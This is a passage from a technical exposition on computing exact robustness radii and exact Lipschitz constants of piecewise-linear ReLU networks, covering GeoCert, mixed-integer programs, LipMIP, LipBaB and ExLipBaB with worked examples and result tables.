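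The same search gives different radii in other norms. In the maximum norm the radius is 0.4, and the nearest boundary point is again (0.2, 0.3). In the sum norm the radius is 0.6 and the nearest point is (−0.2, 0.5), because changing one input by 0.6 is a smaller total change than changing both by 0.4, which adds up to 0.8.

### Why the first boundary is the nearest

Suppose the nearest boundary point is z, at distance r, and the search has not yet opened a piece that contains it. The straight line from x0 to z must then leave the opened pieces through a facet in the queue. That facet is at most r away, so the search takes it before any boundary part farther than r. Once a piece that contains z is open, the boundary part at distance r is also in the queue. The search therefore never takes a more distant boundary part first.

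By the same argument, the search can stop early and still give a valid lower bound on the radius. This bound is the distance of the next item in the queue, because reaching another class from x0 means crossing an item in the queue first. The distances of the items taken from the queue never decrease, so the bound never gets worse. The nearest part of the decision boundary found so far gives an upper bound.

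This reasoning relies on a result by Jordan and colleagues, who prove that the pieces form a polyhedral complex, which means that any two pieces that touch meet in a common face of both. The outer boundary of the opened pieces therefore consists of whole facets that each belong to only one opened piece, and there are never more of these than the pieces have facets in total. The boundary of an arbitrary union of polytopes can have many more parts. Jordan and colleagues construct k polytopes in n dimensions, each defined by only two inequalities, whose union has a boundary made up of at least on the order of k^(n−1) convex parts.

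### Making the search smaller

Any input that receives a different class gives an upper bound U on the radius, and the search can ignore everything farther away than U. In the example, an attack might find the boundary point (−0.2, 0.5) at distance 0.6. The ball of that radius lies inside the box [−0.8, 0.4] × [−0.7, 0.5], where x1 + x2 − 1 is at most −0.1. The third neuron is therefore inactive throughout the ball, and the search need not compute the distance to any of its facets.

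If L bounds how fast the lead over a rival class can shrink with distance, a point y with lead g(y) is at least g(y)/L away from a tie with that class. GeoCert can also use this bound to order the facets in its queue, ranking each by the minimum of ‖y − x0‖ + g(y)/L over the points y on the facet, with the rival that gives the smallest value. This puts facets where the network is very confident later in the queue. The added term is zero on the decision boundary, so the first part of the boundary that the search takes from the queue is still the nearest.

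Jordan and colleagues counted the pieces opened with each order, averaged over 50 images of digits. The new order reduced the average from 90.3 to 27.5 on a network with 40 hidden neurons trained on all ten digits, and from 17.1 to 9.7 on a network with 70 neurons. With either order, the smaller network needed more pieces, so the number of neurons was a poor guide to the work involved.

### How GeoCert compares with mixed-integer programming

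A mixed-integer program can also find the radius directly. We take the exact encoding of the network from safety verification, require f_s(x) ≥ f_k(x), and minimise the distance from x to x0. We solve one such program for each rival class s, and the smallest result is the exact radius. In the maximum norm, the distance is a variable t with −t ≤ x_i − x0_i ≤ t for every input i, so the constraints stay linear. In the Euclidean norm, the objective is quadratic.

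Jordan and colleagues compared the two approaches on networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. The networks have 784 inputs and either 40 hidden neurons in two layers or 70 in three. The table gives averages over 128 images. Fast-Lip is a quick method that uses a Lipschitz constant to compute a lower bound on the distance.

| Hidden neurons | Norm | Fast-Lip bound | Exact radius | GeoCert | Mixed-integer program |
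|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | maximum | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | maximum | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 | Euclidean | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | Euclidean | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

Both exact methods found the same average radii, but the mixed-integer program was faster every time, and Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that this is typical. They claim that GeoCert's advantage is the lower bound it provides while it runs. To test this, they gave each method five minutes per image on a network with three layers of 20 neurons, and neither exact method finished in that time. On the five images they report, GeoCert's lower bounds were 3% to 28% higher than Fast-Lip's and higher than those from mixed-integer programming.

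The comparison with mixed-integer programming is not quite fair. In this experiment the solver checked the fixed radii 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 in turn instead of minimising the distance, so it could report a bound of 1 or 2 but nothing in between. A better test would have used a solver that minimises the distance directly, which also produces a rising lower bound while it runs.

### Bisection with a complete verifier

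We can narrow down the radius by bisection with any complete verifier that answers the fixed-radius question. We start with an interval that contains the radius, test the midpoint, and keep the half that contains it. If we start with the interval from 0 to 1 for x0 = (−0.2, −0.1) in the example network, the verifier would confirm robustness at 0.5, refute it at 0.75 and 0.625, and confirm it at 0.5625. After these four tests, the radius must lie between 0.5625 and 0.625.

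Each question halves the interval, so narrowing it from a width of 1 to 0.0001 takes 14 questions. A counterexample can speed this up, because its distance from x0 is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. At ε = 0.75, the verifier might return (0.25, 0.35), which is only 0.636 from x0. The result is still an interval instead of a single number, but we can make it as narrow as we like.

Bisection's main advantage is that it can use the fastest verifiers available. It has two drawbacks compared with GeoCert. As Jordan and colleagues point out, the usual implementation starts from scratch for each new radius, while GeoCert continues from the pieces it has already opened. The verification problems also become harder as ε approaches the true radius, because the smallest margin in the ball approaches zero and loose bounds can no longer determine its sign.

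A ball in the maximum or sum norm is a polytope, so every safety verification method can take it as an input region. A Euclidean ball is not a polytope because its surface is curved. Croce and colleagues stopped using mixed-integer verification for the Euclidean norm because the solver hit its two-minute limit in almost every case.

Tran and colleagues ran a similar search in the maximum norm, with a tolerance of 0.0001, for the largest safe change to a handwritten digit. On the 140-neuron network, the search with exact stars reached 0.0058 before memory ran out, so this value is only a lower bound and the true radius may be much larger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the bound is about 1.5 of the 255 grey levels.

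Jordan and colleagues found average radii of about 0.19 in the same norm, more than 30 times larger. This is probably because their networks had at most half as many neurons, only had to separate two digits, and were trained with a penalty on large weights. A ball of radius 0.19 met only about six pieces of the 70-neuron network on average. Exact stars have to process every piece that meets the ball, and in Tran and colleagues' experiment there were already too many pieces at a radius of 0.0058.

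Each linear piece of a ReLU network is easy to handle here too, because the decision boundary within it lies on a hyperplane, which has only one point nearest to the input. Alexandr and colleagues contrast this with networks that have polynomial activation functions, where the boundary is curved. Even a single quadratic boundary in n dimensions typically has 2n candidates for the nearest point, counting complex solutions. Their exact method for such networks computes all the candidates and keeps the nearest real one.

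In a ReLU network, the nearest boundary point can jump from one piece to another as the input moves. If we keep x2 = −0.1 in the example network and decrease x1 from −0.2, the nearest boundary point stays in piece 110 until x1 reaches about −0.249, then jumps to piece 010. The radius changes continuously, but the nearest counterexamples for two very close inputs may be far apart.

### Testing attacks and verifiers against exact radii

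Researchers often estimate robustness by attacking the network, which means searching for a nearby input that the network classifies differently. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius. It does not show how much closer another such input might be, but the exact radius does.

Croce and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method for finding small Euclidean changes, on their traffic-sign network with one hidden layer. They knew the exact radius for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. The attack overestimated it by at least 10% on 2,330 images and by at least 20% on 1,145, and the largest error was 235%. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while computing the exact radii and lower bounds took 1,701. Jordan and colleagues found a larger gap on handwritten digits, where GeoCert found inputs that were on average 31.6% closer than those from the same attack.

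Troxell and colleagues use exact radii to test verifiers. The organisers of verification competitions usually don't know the correct answers to the questions they set. They count a network as robust when no tool finds a valid counterexample, and they settle some disagreements between tools by majority vote. Troxell and colleagues instead compute the radius in the maximum norm with a mixed-integer program. For any ε below this radius, the correct answer is "robust", and the question becomes harder as ε approaches the radius.

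Their test collection also contains networks that are robust by construction, so no solver is needed to establish their robustness. Using the whole collection, they found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error in widely used verifiers. If a question is based on a computed radius and ε is extremely close to that radius, a rounding error in the mixed-integer solver could make the supposedly correct answer wrong.

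## What the Lipschitz constant of a piecewise-linear network is

The Lipschitz constant of a network over a region is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance d within the region never changes the output by more than L·d. It measures the network's steepest slope in that region. A robustness radius applies to a single input, but one Lipschitz constant gives lower bounds on the robustness radii of many inputs.

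The definition needs one norm for the inputs and one for the outputs. For an input norm p, an output norm q and a region Ω, the constant is

L_{p→q}(f, Ω) = sup { ‖f(x) − f(y)‖_q / ‖x − y‖_p : x, y ∈ Ω, x ≠ y },

where sup stands for the least upper bound. The constant is global if Ω is the whole input space and local if Ω is a smaller region. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, warns against confusing this with the mathematical term "locally Lipschitz", which only requires some finite constant near every point.

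For an affine function f(x) = Ax + b, the ratio is ‖A(x − y)‖_q / ‖x − y‖_p, so only the direction of x − y matters. The constant is then the operator norm of A:

‖A‖_{p→q} = max { ‖Av‖_q : ‖v‖_p = 1 }.

When the input and output use the same norm, the operator norm of A is its largest singular value for the Euclidean norm, the largest sum of absolute values in a row for the maximum norm, and the largest sum of absolute values in a column for the sum norm.

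If the network has a single output, A is the gradient, and we measure it in the dual of the input norm, as in the formula for the distance to a hyperplane. For example, if we measure inputs in the maximum norm, we measure the gradient in the sum norm. Papers usually name the constant after the input norm.

### The largest slope on any piece

Let Ω be an open convex region, and let J_1, …, J_k be the Jacobians on the pieces that meet Ω. Then

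L_{p→q}(f, Ω) = max over i of ‖J_i‖_{p→q}.

To prove this, call the maximum on the right M. We first show that the constant is at most M:

1. Take any two points x and y in Ω. Because Ω is convex, the straight segment between them stays in Ω.
2. Each piece is convex, so the pieces divide the segment into finitely many parts, each within one piece.
3. On a part from u to v in piece i, the output changes by J_i(v − u), which has norm at most M·‖v − u‖_p.
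4. The parts lie on one straight line, so their lengths add up to ‖x − y‖_p. By the triangle inequality, the total change in the output is at most M·‖x − y‖_p.

The constant is also at least M. For the piece whose Jacobian has the largest norm, some direction v with ‖v‖_p = 1 attains that norm. A short enough step in direction v from a point of Ω inside the piece stays within the piece and changes the output by exactly M times the length of the step.

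Every ReLU network has finitely many pieces, so its global constant is finite. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the attention layers of language models generally have no finite global constant, because their slope grows with the size of the input. Splittgerber uses the same formula for other piecewise-linear networks, such as those with max pooling.

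In the example network, only pieces 110 and 111 meet the open unit square, where both inputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the local Euclidean Lipschitz constant on the square is √2. Over the whole plane, the steepest pieces are 101 and 011, with gradients (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), so the global constant is √5.

### Why the borders add nothing

The network has no ordinary derivative on a border between pieces with different Jacobians. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) handles these points with the Clarke Jacobian. The Clarke Jacobian at a point is the smallest convex set that contains all limits of Jacobians at differentiable points approaching it. For a ReLU network, this set consists of the Jacobians of the pieces that meet at the point and all their weighted averages.

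An average cannot have a larger norm than every matrix that went into it. For two Jacobians A and B and a weight λ between 0 and 1, the triangle inequality gives

‖λA + (1 − λ)B‖ ≤ λ‖A‖ + (1 − λ)‖B‖ ≤ max(‖A‖, ‖B‖).

On the border between pieces 110 and 111, for instance, the Clarke Jacobian contains every gradient (s, s) with s between −1 and 1. The two longest, (−1, −1) and (1, 1), are the gradients of the two pieces. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021) note in *LipBaB* that we can therefore ignore the points where the network is not differentiable.

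### Why the region has to be convex and open

Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open set, but their proof follows the straight segment from x to y, which can go outside the set if the set is not convex. The theorem can then fail, even if the set is connected.

Suppose we remove pieces 101 and 011 from the box of the example network and keep the interior of what remains. No remaining piece has a slope above √2. But f is 1.5 at (1.5, −0.5) and 0.25 at (1.75, 0), and these points are 0.559 apart, so the ratio of the change in f to the distance is √5. Both points lie on the edge of the region, so pairs of points inside it have ratios arbitrarily close to √5. The segment between the two points crosses piece 101, and removing that piece from the region does not change the values of f at either point. The algorithms in all three papers work on boxes or other convex polytopes, so this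 difference between the largest slope and the Lipschitz constant does not affect their results.

Openness matters because a closed region can touch pieces without entering their interiors. The closed unit square touches piece 101 at the corner (1, 0) and piece 011 at (0, 1). Counting these two pieces would raise the maximum from √2 to √5, but the square's true constant is √2, the same as its interior's, because f is continuous. Bhowmick and colleagues avoid this by describing each region with strict inequalities. Once the inequalities fix the state of every neuron, any point that satisfies them lies inside a piece, where the Jacobian exists.

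### False slopes from automatic differentiation

Software normally computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule neuron by neuron. The software has to assign ReLU a slope at zero, where the derivative does not exist. Any slope between 0 and 1 is reasonable for a single ReLU, but the computed gradient can be wrong when several ReLUs switch at the same point.

The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, the chain rule incorrectly gives 2 if the software sets ReLU's slope at zero to 1, and 0 if it sets it to 0. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets it to 0. Jordan and Dimakis show that PyTorch then returns a slope of 2 at x = 0 for 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which also equals x.

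The wrong values come from activation patterns that don't correspond to any linear piece. Giving both neurons slope 1 means pattern 11, which requires x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 and so occurs only at x = 0. The network's two pieces have patterns 10 and 01, and its slope is 1 on both.

Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule always returns an element of the Clarke Jacobian if the network is in general position. A network is in general position if the borders of any k neurons either do not meet or meet only in sets of dimension n − k, where n is the number of inputs. The example above violates this condition because two borders coincide at a point and there is only one input. Almost all choices of weights and biases put a network in general position. Networks without biases are an important exception, because all their first-layer borders pass through the origin. The maximum-over-pieces formula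 does not need general position, since it uses Jacobians only from inside the pieces.

### Infeasible patterns and the product of layer norms

Patterns that no input produces can also inflate the maximum. The Jacobian formula J = W_L·Λ_{L−1}·W_{L−1}···Λ_1·W_1 gives a matrix for every pattern, including these. For the infeasible pattern 001 of the example network, it gives the gradient (−2, −2), whose Euclidean norm is 2√2. The maximum over all eight patterns is still a valid upper bound because it includes the seven real pieces, but it is larger than the true constant of √5.

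The simplest upper bound needs no patterns. The operator norm of a product is at most the product of the operator norms, and each Λ has norm at most 1, so

‖J‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · ‖W_{L−1}‖ ··· ‖W_1‖.

This layer product is quick to compute and holds over the whole input space. For the example network, W_1 has Euclidean norm √3 and W_2 has norm √6, which gives √18. The table compares the exact constants with these two bounds:

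| Quantity | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm | Sum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, open unit square | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| Exact, whole plane | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 3 | 2 |
| Maximum over all eight patterns | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer product | √18 ≈ 4.24 | 8 | 4 |

The layer product is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. The first layer stretches the direction (1, 1) the most and maps it to (1, 1, 2), but the output layer responds most strongly to (1, 1, −2). A ReLU can set a coordinate to zero but can't reverse its sign, so no input produces both worst cases together.

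The same thing happens with the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but both layers have norm √2, so the layer product is 2. Splittgerber reports that *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves that no ReLU network with a layer product below 2 can represent this function. Splittgerber also trained ReLU networks to imitate it from 20 random starting points. Their exact constants averaged 1.15, while their layer products averaged 3.12.

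On three ReLU networks trained on real tabular data, Splittgerber found that the layer product was between 1.3 and 3.4 times the exact global constant. Jordan and Dimakis found that their version of the layer product was about 3 times the exact constant for networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and about 11 times for networks trained on synthetic data. Part of this gap arises because they compared a global bound with a local constant and converted the bound from the Euclidean norm by multiplying it by the square root of the number of inputs.

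### From a Lipschitz constant to a robustness radius

GeoCert's second search order already relies on a bound of this kind. If g = f_k − f_s is the lead of the winning class k over a rival class s, and L is a Lipschitz constant of g, then x0 is at least g(x0)/L away from a tie with s. Taking the smallest value over all rivals gives

r(x0) ≥ min over s ≠ k of (f_k(x0) − f_s(x0)) / L_s,

where L_s is the constant of f_k − f_s. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) states the bound in this form. Any upper bound on L_s also gives a valid result, but a smaller one.

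For the example network with its threshold at 1/2, the input x0 = (−0.2, −0.1) has output 0, so the output has to rise by 0.5. The Euclidean bounds are:

| Constant used | Value | Lower bound on the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 4.243 | 0.118 |
| Maximum over all eight patterns | 2.828 | 0.177 |
| Exact global constant | 2.236 | 0.224 |
| Exact local constant | 1.414 | 0.354 |
| True radius, for comparison | | 0.566 |

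The local constant is valid only inside the region for which we computed it. For instance, the network is constant within 0.1 of x0, so L = 0 there. Dividing g(x0) by this L would suggest an infinite radius, but this L does not apply to inputs farther away. If L is the constant on a ball of radius R around x0, the correct bound is the smaller of R and g(x0)/L. Here, any R between 0.354 and about 1.1 gives a bound of 0.354, because the ball overlaps piece 110 but not the steeper pieces 101 and 011.

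The benefit of a local constant depends on the network. For one of Splittgerber's networks, with 11 inputs and an activation function that sorts pairs of values, the exact constant was 3.32 when every input stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. It rose to 4.12 for inputs between −0.4 and 0.4. The global constant was 4.23, which is 27% larger than the constant for the smallest region.

With several classes, it also matters which function the constant describes. If we know only the constant of the whole vector of scores, the bound becomes

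r(x0) ≥ m / (2^(1−1/p) · L_{p→p}(f)),

where m is the lead over the strongest rival. Luo and colleagues derive the extra factor, which is √2 in the Euclidean norm and 2 in the maximum norm. It allows for the worst case, in which the winning score falls while the rival's rises.

We can write the example as a two-class network by giving one class the score f and the other the constant score 1/2. The vector of scores still has the global Lipschitz constant √5, so the formula gives 0.5/(√2·√5) ≈ 0.158. The factor √2 allows for both scores changing, which is unnecessary here because only one can change. Using the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores gives the better bound 0.5/√5 ≈ 0.224. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) uses the constants of such differences for its bound.

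### Why an exact constant can give a loose radius

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives two reasons why radii from Lipschitz constants may be loose. Tight bounds on the constant are hard to obtain, and even a tight constant describes only the worst case near the input. Exact computation removes only the first problem. In the example, the exact local constant is √2, but the bound it gives is only 63% of the true radius. Exact local constants therefore do not generally give exact certified radii, contrary to what Luo and colleagues write.

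We can see why by following the straight line from x0 to the nearest boundary point, (0.2, 0.3). The first quarter of the line lies in piece 000, where the output stays at 0. The second quarter lies in piece 010, where the output rises to 0.1, and the second half lies in piece 110, where it rises to 0.5. The slope reaches √2 only in the second half and averages 0.88 over the whole line, but the bound uses √2 throughout.

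The bound is exact if the slope stays at its steepest all the way to the boundary. This is the case for the earlier input (0.3, 0.1), because its nearest boundary point lies in the same piece.

A global constant can be far worse. *Formal Guarantees* argues that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and that these transitions determine its global constant. For example, the network

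f(x) = ReLU(100x + 1/2) − ReLU(100x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 between x = −0.005 and x = 0.005, with a slope of 100. With a threshold of 1/2, the input x = −1 has a robustness radius of 1. The exact global constant gives a bound of 0.5/100 = 0.005, which is 200 times too small. The local constant works much better here: it is 0 on the ball of radius 0.995, so it proves a radius of 0.995.

A network that rises more gradually can classify the same inputs and have a much better global bound. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant* shows that if inputs from two classes are always at least c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c separates the classes and guarantees a radius of c/2 for each input. The paper argues that training methods of the time fell well short of this guarantee because they underfitted, failing to achieve good guarantees even on the training data. Methods that rely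 on Lipschitz bounds therefore control the constant during training and include the guaranteed radius in the training objective, as *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* explains.

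## Algorithms that compute the exact Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm of any piece's Jacobian, so a complete list of pieces gives it directly. For the example network, we only need to compare seven gradients. Larger networks can have too many pieces to list, but we can skip a piece once we know it is not the steepest. The exact algorithms therefore use upper bounds on the slope to rule out many pieces at once. LipMIP uses a mixed-integer solver for the search, while LipBaB and its extension ExLipBaB run their own branch and bound. All three can take exponential time, since the problem is NP-hard.

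### LipMIP: encoding the gradient

The mixed-integer programs used in verification encode the forward pass, which computes a network's outputs. LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's method, also encodes the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and maximises the gradient's norm.

As in those programs, a binary variable a records the state of every undecided neuron, whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0:

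l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

z must be at least 0 if a = 1 and at most 0 if a = 0. The paper's printed version of these inequalities seems to mix up l and u, which would exclude some valid inputs.

The backward pass applies the chain rule from the output to the input. For a network with one output, it starts from y_{L−1} = W_Lᵀ and continues with

y_{k−1} = W_kᵀ Λ_k y_k for k = L−1, …, 1.

The last vector, y_0, is the gradient. The diagonal of Λ_k contains the binary variables of layer k, so each step multiplies an unknown number y by an unknown binary a. This product is not linear. But if y lies between m and M, four linear inequalities force a new variable s to equal a·y:

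y − M(1 − a) ≤ s ≤ y − m(1 − a), m·a ≤ s ≤ M·a.

The first pair gives s = y when a = 1, and the second gives s = 0 when a = 0. All the bounds come from interval arithmetic, applied forwards through the network and then backwards, so the input region must be bounded.

Finally, the program must include the norm of the gradient. This is the sum norm if we measure inputs in the maximum norm, and the maximum norm if we measure them in the sum norm. Both are piecewise linear, so a few more binary variables can encode them. LipMIP does not cover the Euclidean norm, which is not piecewise linear.

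The example network has only one hidden layer, so y_1 = (1, 1, −2) is known in advance and the gradient is (a1 − 2·a3, a2 − 2·a3). For the maximum norm, LipMIP maximises

|a1 − 2·a3| + |a2 − 2·a3|.

Without the inequalities that link the three binary variables to the input, the maximum would be 4, at the infeasible pattern 001. The inequalities exclude this pattern and lower the maximum to 3, at 101 and 011. Letting every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1 turns the program into a linear program and raises its maximum on the box [−1, 2]² to about 3.83. Jordan and Dimakis call this relaxation LipLP.

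LipMIP can also handle several outputs by replacing W_Lᵀ with W_Lᵀv and also maximising over the vector v. In a test with 100 classes, a single program covered all rival classes in about 6 seconds, while separate programs for each rival took 98 seconds. However, the single constant has to hold for every rival, and it averaged 350, compared with 72 for the smallest of the separate constants.

### Why LipMIP needs general position

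The program allows both values of a when a neuron's input is exactly zero. If several neurons have zero input at the same point, the solver can choose their states independently, and the resulting combination may not belong to any linear piece. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), LipMIP can report the same false slope of 2 that automatic differentiation can give at x = 0. Automatic differentiation makes this mistake only if someone evaluates the gradient at such a point, but a solver that maximises the slope will search for such points.

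Jordan and Dimakis therefore assume that the network is in general position. Under this assumption, every combination of states that the program allows at a point belongs to a piece that touches the point.

Some of these pieces may touch the input region only from outside, as piece 101 of the example network touches the closed unit square. On that square, LipMIP would return 3 in the maximum norm instead of 2. This is consistent with the theorem behind LipMIP, which gives the constant for an open neighbourhood of the polytope, not for its interior.

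### Measuring the error of other estimators

Most methods for estimating Lipschitz constants are much faster than exact ones, but we can't measure their errors without the true value. Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure these errors in the maximum norm. One test used 20 networks trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, on balls of radius 0.1. The other used 20 networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, on the unit cube. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average in the first test and 39 in the second, with standard deviations close to the averages.

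| Estimator | Method | Average error, digits | Average error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | largest gradient norm at 1,000 random inputs | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | statistical model of extreme values, fitted to sampled gradients | −37% | +28% |
| LipLP | linear relaxation of LipMIP | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | interval bounds on the gradient | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | semidefinite programming | +114% | +39% |
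| SeqLip | greedy search, one layer at a time | +120% | +99% |
| Layer product | product of the layers' norms | +213% | +997% |

The ranking depends heavily on the networks. LipLP gave the tightest upper bound on the digits, but on the synthetic data its bound was more than four times too large, and LipSDP did much better. CLEVER's estimate was too low in one test and too high in the other, so it is not a reliable upper or lower bound.

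The comparison puts LipSDP at a disadvantage because LipSDP bounds the global Euclidean constant, while the test concerns a local constant in the maximum norm. Jordan and Dimakis converted LipSDP's bound by multiplying it by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for the digit networks. They describe using the same factor for the sum norm, where LipSDP's error on digits exceeded 16,000%. The sum norm needs no such factor, because the largest entry of a gradient is never greater than its Euclidean norm. Without the factor, the error would be about 480%.

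We can also stop LipMIP early and use the solver's current upper bound, but this saved little time unless the allowed gap between the solver's bounds was large. On a set of random networks, the exact computation took 363 seconds on average, compared with 356 seconds when stopping at a gap of 10% and 133 seconds at a gap of 100%. On synthetic data, the corresponding times were 60, 51 and 15 seconds.

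Exact constants can also show how training affects a network. For a network with two inputs, Jordan and Dimakis found that the constant rose as training progressed. Unexpectedly, training with a penalty on the squared weights made the constant larger than training without one, while training on adversarial examples reduced it the most. The estimators' errors also grew during training, so an estimate could rise faster than the constant. These results come from one small architecture and one synthetic dataset, and may not carry over to larger networks.

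### LipBaB: splitting where the bound is largest

LipBaB, by Bhowmick and colleagues, starts by finding the neurons that are undecided on the input region. It uses symbolic propagation, which writes each neuron's input as a linear expression in the network's input variables, because plain interval arithmetic would mark too many neurons as undecided. An active neuron passes its expression on unchanged, and an inactive one passes on 0. If an undecided neuron's input is at most u, the algorithm represents its output with a new variable between 0 and u.

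Suppose v is such a variable, with a range from 0 to 2, and two neurons in the next layer receive v + 1 and v + 0.5, so both are active. If a neuron in the layer after that receives their difference, symbolic propagation computes its input as exactly 0.5, so it is active too. Interval arithmetic would give the range −1.5 to 2.5, which doesn't determine whether the neuron is active.

The next step bounds the Jacobian J. In the product of weight matrices and Λ matrices that gives J, the algorithm uses the interval [0, 1] as the diagonal entry of every undecided neuron. Multiplying the matrices with interval arithmetic then gives a range for every entry of J. Let U be the matrix that contains the largest absolute value in each range. For every piece that meets the region,

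‖J‖ ≤ ‖U‖,

because replacing the entries of a matrix with non-negative numbers at least as large in absolute value cannot reduce its operator norm. This holds for every p-norm.

If some neurons are undecided, the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Take the region with the largest bound.
2. In the first layer that has undecided neurons, choose one of them and split the region according to the sign of its input. All earlier layers are fixed, so this input is an affine function of x and both halves are polytopes.
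3. In each half, go through the remaining undecided neurons in order, using linear programs to check whether both signs are still possible. Fix each neuron that has only one possible sign, and stop at the first that has two.
4. Compute the bound for each half. If no undecided neuron remains, the half lies within one piece and the bound is its exact slope.

The search ends when the region with the largest bound lies within a single piece. No other region can contain a steeper slope, so this bound is the exact constant. If we stop earlier, the largest remaining bound is still an upper bound on the constant. We can also choose a factor k and stop once the upper bound is at most k times the steepest exact slope found so far.

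Step 3 is called the feasibility filter. The next split of that half uses the neuron at which the filter stops, so both sides of every split contain valid inputs. The search tree therefore has at most one leaf per piece. If the network has p pieces in the initial region, the search creates at most 2p − 1 regions, including the initial one.

### LipBaB on the example network

On the box [−1, 2]², all three neurons of the example network are undecided. Both entries of the gradient (a1 − 2·a3, a2 − 2·a3) range from −2 to 1, so U = (2, 2) and the initial Euclidean bound is 2√2. The search then continues like this:

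| Region split | Neuron | New regions | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole box | first | x1 > 0 | √5 |
| | | x1 < 0 | 2√2 |
| x1 < 0 | second | x1 < 0, x2 > 0 | √5 |
| | | x1 < 0, x2 < 0 | 0 (exact) |
| x1 < 0, x2 > 0 | third | piece 011 | √5 (exact) |
| | | piece 010 | 1 (exact) |

Where x1 > 0, the first neuron is active and the first entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1. This gives U = (1, 2) and a bound of √5. Where x1 < 0, the first entry can still be −2, so the bound remains 2√2 and the algorithm splits this half next.

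The second split excludes the infeasible pattern 001, which caused the bound of 2√2. Where both inputs are negative, the feasibility filter fixes the third neuron as inactive, so the gradient is 0. Two regions now share the largest bound, √5, and the algorithm can split either one. If it splits the region where x1 < 0 and x2 > 0, this third split isolates piece 011. Its gradient (−2, −1) has norm √5, so the search stops with √5 as the exact constant.

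The search created seven of the 13 possible regions. It never had to separate the four pieces with x1 > 0, because none of them can be steeper than √5.

Bhowmick and colleagues tested LipBaB on one network for the Iris flower dataset and three trained on synthetic data. The input region was [0, 1]⁴ for the Iris network and [0, 0.1]¹⁰ for the others. The table gives their results for the Euclidean norm:

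| Layer sizes | Initial bound | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 3 | 8.81 | 6.77 | 0.09 s |
| 10, 15, 10, 3 | 13.02 | 9.53 | 0.28 s |
| 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | 101.94 | 40.06 | 3.35 s |
| 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | 139.81 | 19.46 | 78.88 s |

Interval bounds become much looser with depth, because every layer adds to the overestimate. The initial bound was about 1.3 times the exact constant for the smallest network and seven times for the largest. For the largest network, LipBaB guaranteed a result within a factor of 2 after 19 seconds and within a factor of 1.5 after 26 seconds, and it computed the exact constant after 79 seconds.

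LipBaB covers several cases that LipMIP does not. It works with the Euclidean norm, and it can compute the global constant if we mark every neuron as undecided and drop the limits on the input. It also doesn't need the network to be in general position, because the strict inequalities that define its regions exclude the borders between pieces.

### ExLipBaB: other activation functions and pruning

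Splittgerber's ExLipBaB extends LipBaB to any network made of continuous piecewise-linear functions. Its main application is MaxMin, an activation function that sorts its inputs in pairs. Researchers use MaxMin in networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant because it avoids some of the limitations ReLU has there. As a first check, ExLipBaB reproduced the constants of all four LipBaB networks to more than ten decimal places.

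A MaxMin pair has two linear cases, since it either keeps the order of its two inputs or swaps them. ExLipBaB splits a region according to which input is larger, just as LipBaB splits it according to the sign of a neuron's input. Sorting a larger group of γ numbers has γ! cases, one for each possible order.

The interval bounds are looser for MaxMin than for ReLU. MaxMin either keeps or swaps each pair, and both operations have operator norm 1 because they preserve Euclidean length. But for an undecided pair, each of the four entries of the 2×2 matrix ranges from 0 to 1, and the matrix with four ones has norm 2. This helps explain why the initial bound for one MaxMin network was 25.3, while the simple layer product was 6.10.

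ExLipBaB also discards any region whose bound does not exceed the steepest slope already found. To allow this from the start, Splittgerber proposes evaluating the Jacobian at a few random inputs, since its norm at any differentiable point is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In one test with five million grid points, this greatly reduced the number of stored regions but not the number of iterations.

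We should expect this from the order of the search. The algorithm always splits the region with the largest bound, which is never below the true constant. It therefore never splits a region whose bound is lower than the true constant, even if that region stays in the list. Pruning such regions saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of splits. A good lower bound can shorten the search only if we stop at an approximate answer.

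The next table gives Splittgerber's results for global Euclidean constants. The networks predict values from three tabular datasets, and the last column shows the estimates from LipSDP.

| Dataset and layer sizes | Activation | Exact constant | Time | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone: 9, 16, 16, 1 | ReLU | 11.21 | 21 s | 11.22 |
| | MaxMin | 4.49 | 358 s | 8.83 |
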